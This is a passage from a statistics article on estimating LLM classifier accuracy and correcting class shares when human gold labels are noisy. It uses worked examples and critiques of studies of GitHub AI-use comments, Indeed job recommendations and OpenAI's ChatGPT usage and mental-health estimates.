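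Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from a task's description whether the class names would be enough. A project team has to find out by labelling some documents and reading the model's errors. In some of them, the model will have applied the written definition while the annotator applied an unwritten rule. If the team wants the written definition, the gold label needs correcting.

### What wrong gold labels do to the measured accuracy

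Suppose a two-class classifier correctly labels 90 of 100 comments, and the annotator who supplies the gold labels mislabels five. The measured accuracy depends on how many of those five the classifier labeled correctly.

| Wrong gold labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five on comments the classifier gets right | 85% |
| Spread at random | 86% on average |
| Four on comments the classifier also gets wrong | 93% |
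| All five on comments the classifier also gets wrong | 95% |

When the annotator and the classifier are both wrong about an item in a two-class task, they give it the same label, so the evaluator counts the classifier's mistake as a success. Wrong gold labels make a classifier's accuracy look too high if it repeats more than half of the annotator's mistakes and too low if it repeats fewer, as with scoring against a majority vote. If people and models miss the same sarcasm, the estimate could easily be too high.

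The confidence interval doesn't account for this bias. With 1,000 labels and random errors, the measured accuracy would be about 86%, with a Wilson interval from 84% to 88%, which excludes the true 90%. PPI has the same problem because it corrects the proxy labels towards the gold labels even when the gold labels are wrong.

Annotator errors distort accuracy estimates most when a class is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and an annotator finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about ten comments. About half of the comments labeled toxic in the gold data are then harmless, and a perfect classifier would appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%.

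If a second person labels the same documents, the disagreements give a rough estimate of the error rate. Two people with the same error rate e and independent mistakes disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of documents, so a disagreement rate of 9.5% implies that each is wrong 5% of the time. If the classifier's mistakes are also independent of theirs, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the corrected accuracy as

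(measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the example this is 0.81 / 0.90, or 90%. The correction depends on the assumption of independence, which often fails. When people make the same mistake, they agree, so estimating e from the disagreement rate gives too low a value.

### Second opinions or new documents

With a fixed budget, each second label from another annotator means one fewer new document. More documents reduce sampling error, while second labels reduce the bias from wrong gold labels. This bias hardly matters in a very small sample, where sampling error is so large, but it doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

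The next table compares having one person label each document with having two people label it and a third decide if they disagree. The classifier is right 90% of the time, each person is wrong 5% of the time, and all mistakes are independent. The figures are the typical error (root mean squared error) of the measured accuracy, in percentage points.

| Total labels | One label per document | Two labels, and a third if they disagree |
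|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

In this case, having a second person label the same documents becomes more useful than labeling new ones at about 50 labels. That threshold would rise to about 320 labels if each person were wrong only 2% of the time, and fall to about 15 if each were wrong 10% of the time. A project can have two people label its first 20 or 30 documents to see roughly which case applies.

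Rechecking only the labels that the classifier disagrees with takes less work than rechecking all of them. If 100 documents have one label each and the classifier disagrees with 14, a second person can relabel those 14, which will include most of the gold labels that wrongly count against the classifier. But this leaves in place the mistakes that the annotator and the classifier share. In the example where they shared four, the estimated accuracy would be 94% instead of the true 90%.

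The second person should therefore also relabel a random sample of the other 86, say 20, and each error found there should count 4.3 times (86/20). A sample of only 20 will make that part of the estimate noisy. The second person should not see the original labels or the classifier's outputs, since either could influence their answers.

None of this helps if everyone misreads the instructions in the same way. A few labels from the person who wrote the definitions would then be more useful than many from other annotators.

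## Reports from projects that relied on LLM classifiers

Many projects use LLM classifiers to estimate how common something is, such as signs of a mental-health emergency among a chatbot's users. The four projects below differ in how many gold labels they had and how they used them. The true figure was unknown in all four, so their reports show what people do in practice but not which method is most accurate.

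### Two classifiers anchored on 400 labels

Programmers who share code on GitHub sometimes leave comments in it saying that an AI tool helped. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, collected 35,278 such comments, each with the code it referred to, to find out which task the AI had helped with and what form the help took.

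Two experienced programmers labelled a random sample of 500 comments, using six classes for the task and four for the form of help. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Super, then labelled every comment. The models agreed on the task for 67% of comments and on the form of help for 57%. The researchers combined the two sets of labels with the Dawid–Skene model, using 400 of the human labels to set its starting values and keeping the other 100 for testing.

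Without gold labels, comparing two classifiers provides very little information about their accuracy. When they disagree, at most one is right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 83% for the task or 79% for the form of help. There is no lower limit, because both could be wrong whenever they agree.

Assuming conditional independence doesn't solve this. The models could also answer "false positive" when a comment didn't refer to AI, which makes seven possible answers. The pairs of answers give 48 independent frequencies, but the Dawid–Skene model has 90 unknowns: six class shares and 42 free entries in each of the two confusion matrices. With a third classifier, there would have been 342 frequencies and only 132 unknowns.

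With two classifiers, many different confusion matrices fit the answers equally well, and the algorithm's starting point determines which one it finds. The 400 human labels therefore supplied most of the information about which classifier to trust when the two disagreed, which happened on a third of comments for the task. There were too few labels to do this well for the rarer classes, such as "code enhancement" (improving existing code), which had only about 16.

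### What the agreement figure hides

On the 100 held-out comments, the combined labels had an AC1 of 0.70 with the human labels for the task and 0.81 for the form of help. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's κ, but it calculates chance agreement differently:

chance agreement = sum over classes of q(1 − q) / (number of classes − 1),

where q is the average of the two annotators' shares for a class. AC1 stays high when one class dominates, even if the annotators rarely agree on the others. In the earlier example of a person and a model whose κ was only 0.14, AC1 would be 0.95.

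Given the class shares, the two AC1 values correspond to raw agreement of roughly 73% and 84%. With 100 labels, the Wilson intervals for these figures are about 64% to 81% and 76% to 90%. The held-out set contained only about four examples of code enhancement and five of bug fixing, too few to measure accuracy on either class.

The published shares suggest that accuracy on some classes was poor. The first four rows below are shares of comments with an identifiable task, and the last is a share of all valid comments.

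| Class | Human labels | 95% interval | Combined LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code enhancement | 5.0% | 3.2–7.5% | 16.0% |
| Bug fixing | 6.5% | 4.4–9.3% | 1.5% |
| Testing | 5.7% | 3.8–8.4% | 5.2% |
| Documentation | 4.0% | 2.5–6.4% | 5.1% |
| Form of help unclear | 9.6% | 7.3–12.5% | 28.8% |

Classifier error is the most likely explanation for the first two differences. Both columns describe the same population, and the differences are far too large to be sampling error. The human sample contained relatively more JavaScript, but correcting for that could raise the share of code enhancement only to about 6%. Al Mujahid and colleagues instead take the higher figure for code enhancement as a sign that developers also use AI to improve code, and the lower figure for bug fixing as a sign that developers seldom ask AI for help with bugs.

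If code enhancement really makes up 5% of these comments but the classifiers put 16% in that class, at most about a third of those 16% belong there. This weakens the study's finding that code enhancement's share rose by about 0.1 percentage points a month (p = 0.049), because most of the comments behind that trend probably belong to other classes.

The human counts have problems too. The six task counts add up to 544 instead of 500, so some comments may have been counted twice. The annotators also discarded 173 false positives, such as comments by people named Claude, and drew replacements, so the final 500 labels seem to contain no false positives. The classifiers later excluded 7,697 comments, or 22%, as false positives, and the discarded labels would have been useful for checking those exclusions. The annotators discarded about 26% of the comments they read, which makes the classifiers'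 22% look plausible, but the similar rates don't show whether the classifiers excluded the right comments.

For the rare classes, the human labels alone give a better estimate than the combined labels. PPI might have improved on that estimate by using one model's labels as the proxy and the human labels to correct their bias. The Dawid–Skene model's labels would be a less suitable proxy, because 400 of the 500 human labels were already used to produce them.

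### A correction that doubled the interval

The job site Indeed used an LLM to classify about 4,000 records of poor job recommendations related to work experience and corrected the result, as described in its paper *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*. It wanted to know what share of these problems it could address with information its matching system could already represent. A high share would favour making better use of that information over finding new ways to represent job requirements.

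The LLM's labels gave a share of 56.4%. People checked about 100 records, which gave a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. Correcting for these rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula raised the estimate to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. The company Indeed used the estimate in its decision to proceed, without treating it as a precise threshold.

The interval is valid but very wide, and it doesn't establish that the share is above half. If the 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given a narrower interval. At a true share of 66.6%, it would extend about 9 points either way, compared with 19 for the published one. The corrected estimate was therefore about as precise as one from 24 randomly sampled human labels. With these error rates, PPI++ would have narrowed the interval to about 8 points either way.

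Indeed doesn't state how it chose the 100 records, and the best method depends on that. If reviewers chose equal numbers of truly positive and truly negative records, as in Indeed's own simulations, the human labels alone would give a misleading estimate of the share of positives, but Rogan–Gladen would still work.

A third possibility is that reviewers checked equal numbers of records that the LLM had accepted and rejected. This is a natural way to look for both kinds of mistake, but it distorts the estimated error rates. If Indeed's published figures were correct, such a sample would give a sensitivity of about 68% and a specificity of about 82%, and the formula would give 76% instead of 66.6%. Weighting each record by the inverse of its selection probability would remove this bias.

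### Gold labels from another chatbot's users

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used prompted models to classify a random sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans by topic, type of request and whether they were related to work. Nobody was allowed to read the messages. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% between 2024 and 2025.

According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the researchers did not read users' messages, to protect their privacy. The gold labels came instead from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that users of another chatbot had agreed to share. A critical blog post, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, gives the size of this validation set as 149 conversations. Agreement between the human annotators was moderate for topic (κ = 0.46) and close to chance for interaction quality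 (κ = 0.13).

If a classifier matched the human labels on 85% of 149 conversations, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 79% to 90%. That interval would apply to WildChat, but it might not hold for ChatGPT, whose users may write different kinds of messages. PPI would not be valid here, because the labelled examples are not a random sample of the pool. Rogan–Gladen would be valid only if the classifier's error rates were the same on both chatbots, which nobody can check without reading ChatGPT messages.

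OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. Its *Download data and methodology* describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month, classified with the same prompts and again checked against WildChat. The sampling error for a share near 50% is about 0.3 percentage points either way. OpenAI adjusts for changes in its sampling rate and adds random noise of a known size for privacy, but it describes no correction for classifier error, which could easily be larger than either the sampling error or the added noise.

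The rise in non-work messages is still credible. If the classifier's error rates stay the same over time, a measured change equals the true change multiplied by s + t − 1, where s and t are the classifier's accuracies on the two classes. Constant errors therefore make a trend look smaller but cannot create one. With 90% accuracy on both classes, a measured rise of 20 points would mean a true rise of 25 points.

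Classification bias could explain the rise, as the blog post suggests, only if the classifier's error rates had changed greatly. If the true share of non-work messages had stayed at 53%, for example, the share of work messages misclassified as non-work would have had to increase by about 43 points to produce a 20-point rise.

The shares of individual topics are less certain because they depend on fine distinctions. OpenAI's published prompt lists "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring, which counts as practical guidance, and "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of a request for specific information, which counts as seeking information. Two careful people could easily classify such questions differently, and a slightly different rule could move many messages from one of ChatGPT's largest categories to another.

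### When false alarms could account for the whole figure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) covers much rarer classes. It estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is more than a million people.

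OpenAI does not report the number of gold labels, the error rates or an interval for these estimates. It does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether users showed signs of an emergency. It warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also says that detecting a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false positives, but it does not say whether it subtracted these from the published figures.

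Whether the 0.07% figure was corrected for classifier errors matters a great deal. Suppose it is the uncorrected share of users that a classifier flagged, and the classifier's sensitivity is 80%. With a specificity of 99.99%, the true share would be 0.075%, or about 600,000 people. With a specificity of 99.95%, it would be 0.025%, or about 200,000. At 99.93%, false positives alone could account for the entire 0.07%.

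Confirming a specificity above 99.99% from a random sample would require about 38,000 unaffected users with no false alarms. Checking a few hundred flagged users would take much less work, but it would not reveal missed cases.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the flags are not all random mistakes. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If users sent about as many messages each in October, each flagged user sent about four flagged messages, or between two and six after allowing for rounding. Random false alarms would rarely flag the same user more than once. But a novelist writing about psychosis could trigger many flags, so the clustering doesn't show that most flagged users were in distress.

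### From reported agreement to a corrected rate

| Project | Gold labels | Source of the labels | Published rates corrected for classifier error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use on GitHub | 500 | Random sample, with false positives replaced | No |
| Job recommendations at Indeed | About 100 | Not stated | Yes |
| Uses of ChatGPT | 149 | Another chatbot's users | No correction described |
| Mental-health emergencies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

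The GitHub and ChatGPT studies used human labels to check their classifiers, but published the classifiers' counts without correcting them. The GitHub study also used its labels to help combine the two models' answers. Only Indeed reported using its labels to correct the published rate.

Readers cannot correct the class shares from an agreement figure alone. Agreement of about 73% allows an error of up to 27 points in the share of any one class, so the 11-point gap for code enhancement on GitHub is compatible with the reported agreement. A confusion table from a random labelled sample would show which classes gain or lose documents and let readers calculate a correction themselves.

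A project can also avoid the problem by publishing the human-labelled share. *The Washington Post* did this for a collection of 47,000 public ChatGPT conversations. According to *ChatGPT usage*, which summarises the newspaper's method, people classified a random sample of 500 conversations by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. This is the ordinary sampling margin for a share of 50%, slightly reduced because the collection is finite. An AI classified 2,000 conversations, including these 500, so the newspaper also had the data for PPI.

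Having many human labels doesn't help if they cover only the difficult documents. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs judge whether passages in company accounts met particular accounting rules. The models agreed on 11,161 passage-rule pairs, and the researchers accepted those labels without human review. Accounting analysts labelled the 8,837 pairs on which the models disagreed.

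These labels can measure accuracy on the disputed pairs, but not on the whole dataset, because the undisputed pairs had no chance of human review. On MultiNLI, nine models were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they all agreed. The same error rate here would mean about 1,000 wrong labels among the 11,161 undisputed pairs. Reviewing a random 200 of those pairs would estimate their actual error rate to within about 4 percentage points and would add 2% to the number of human labels.
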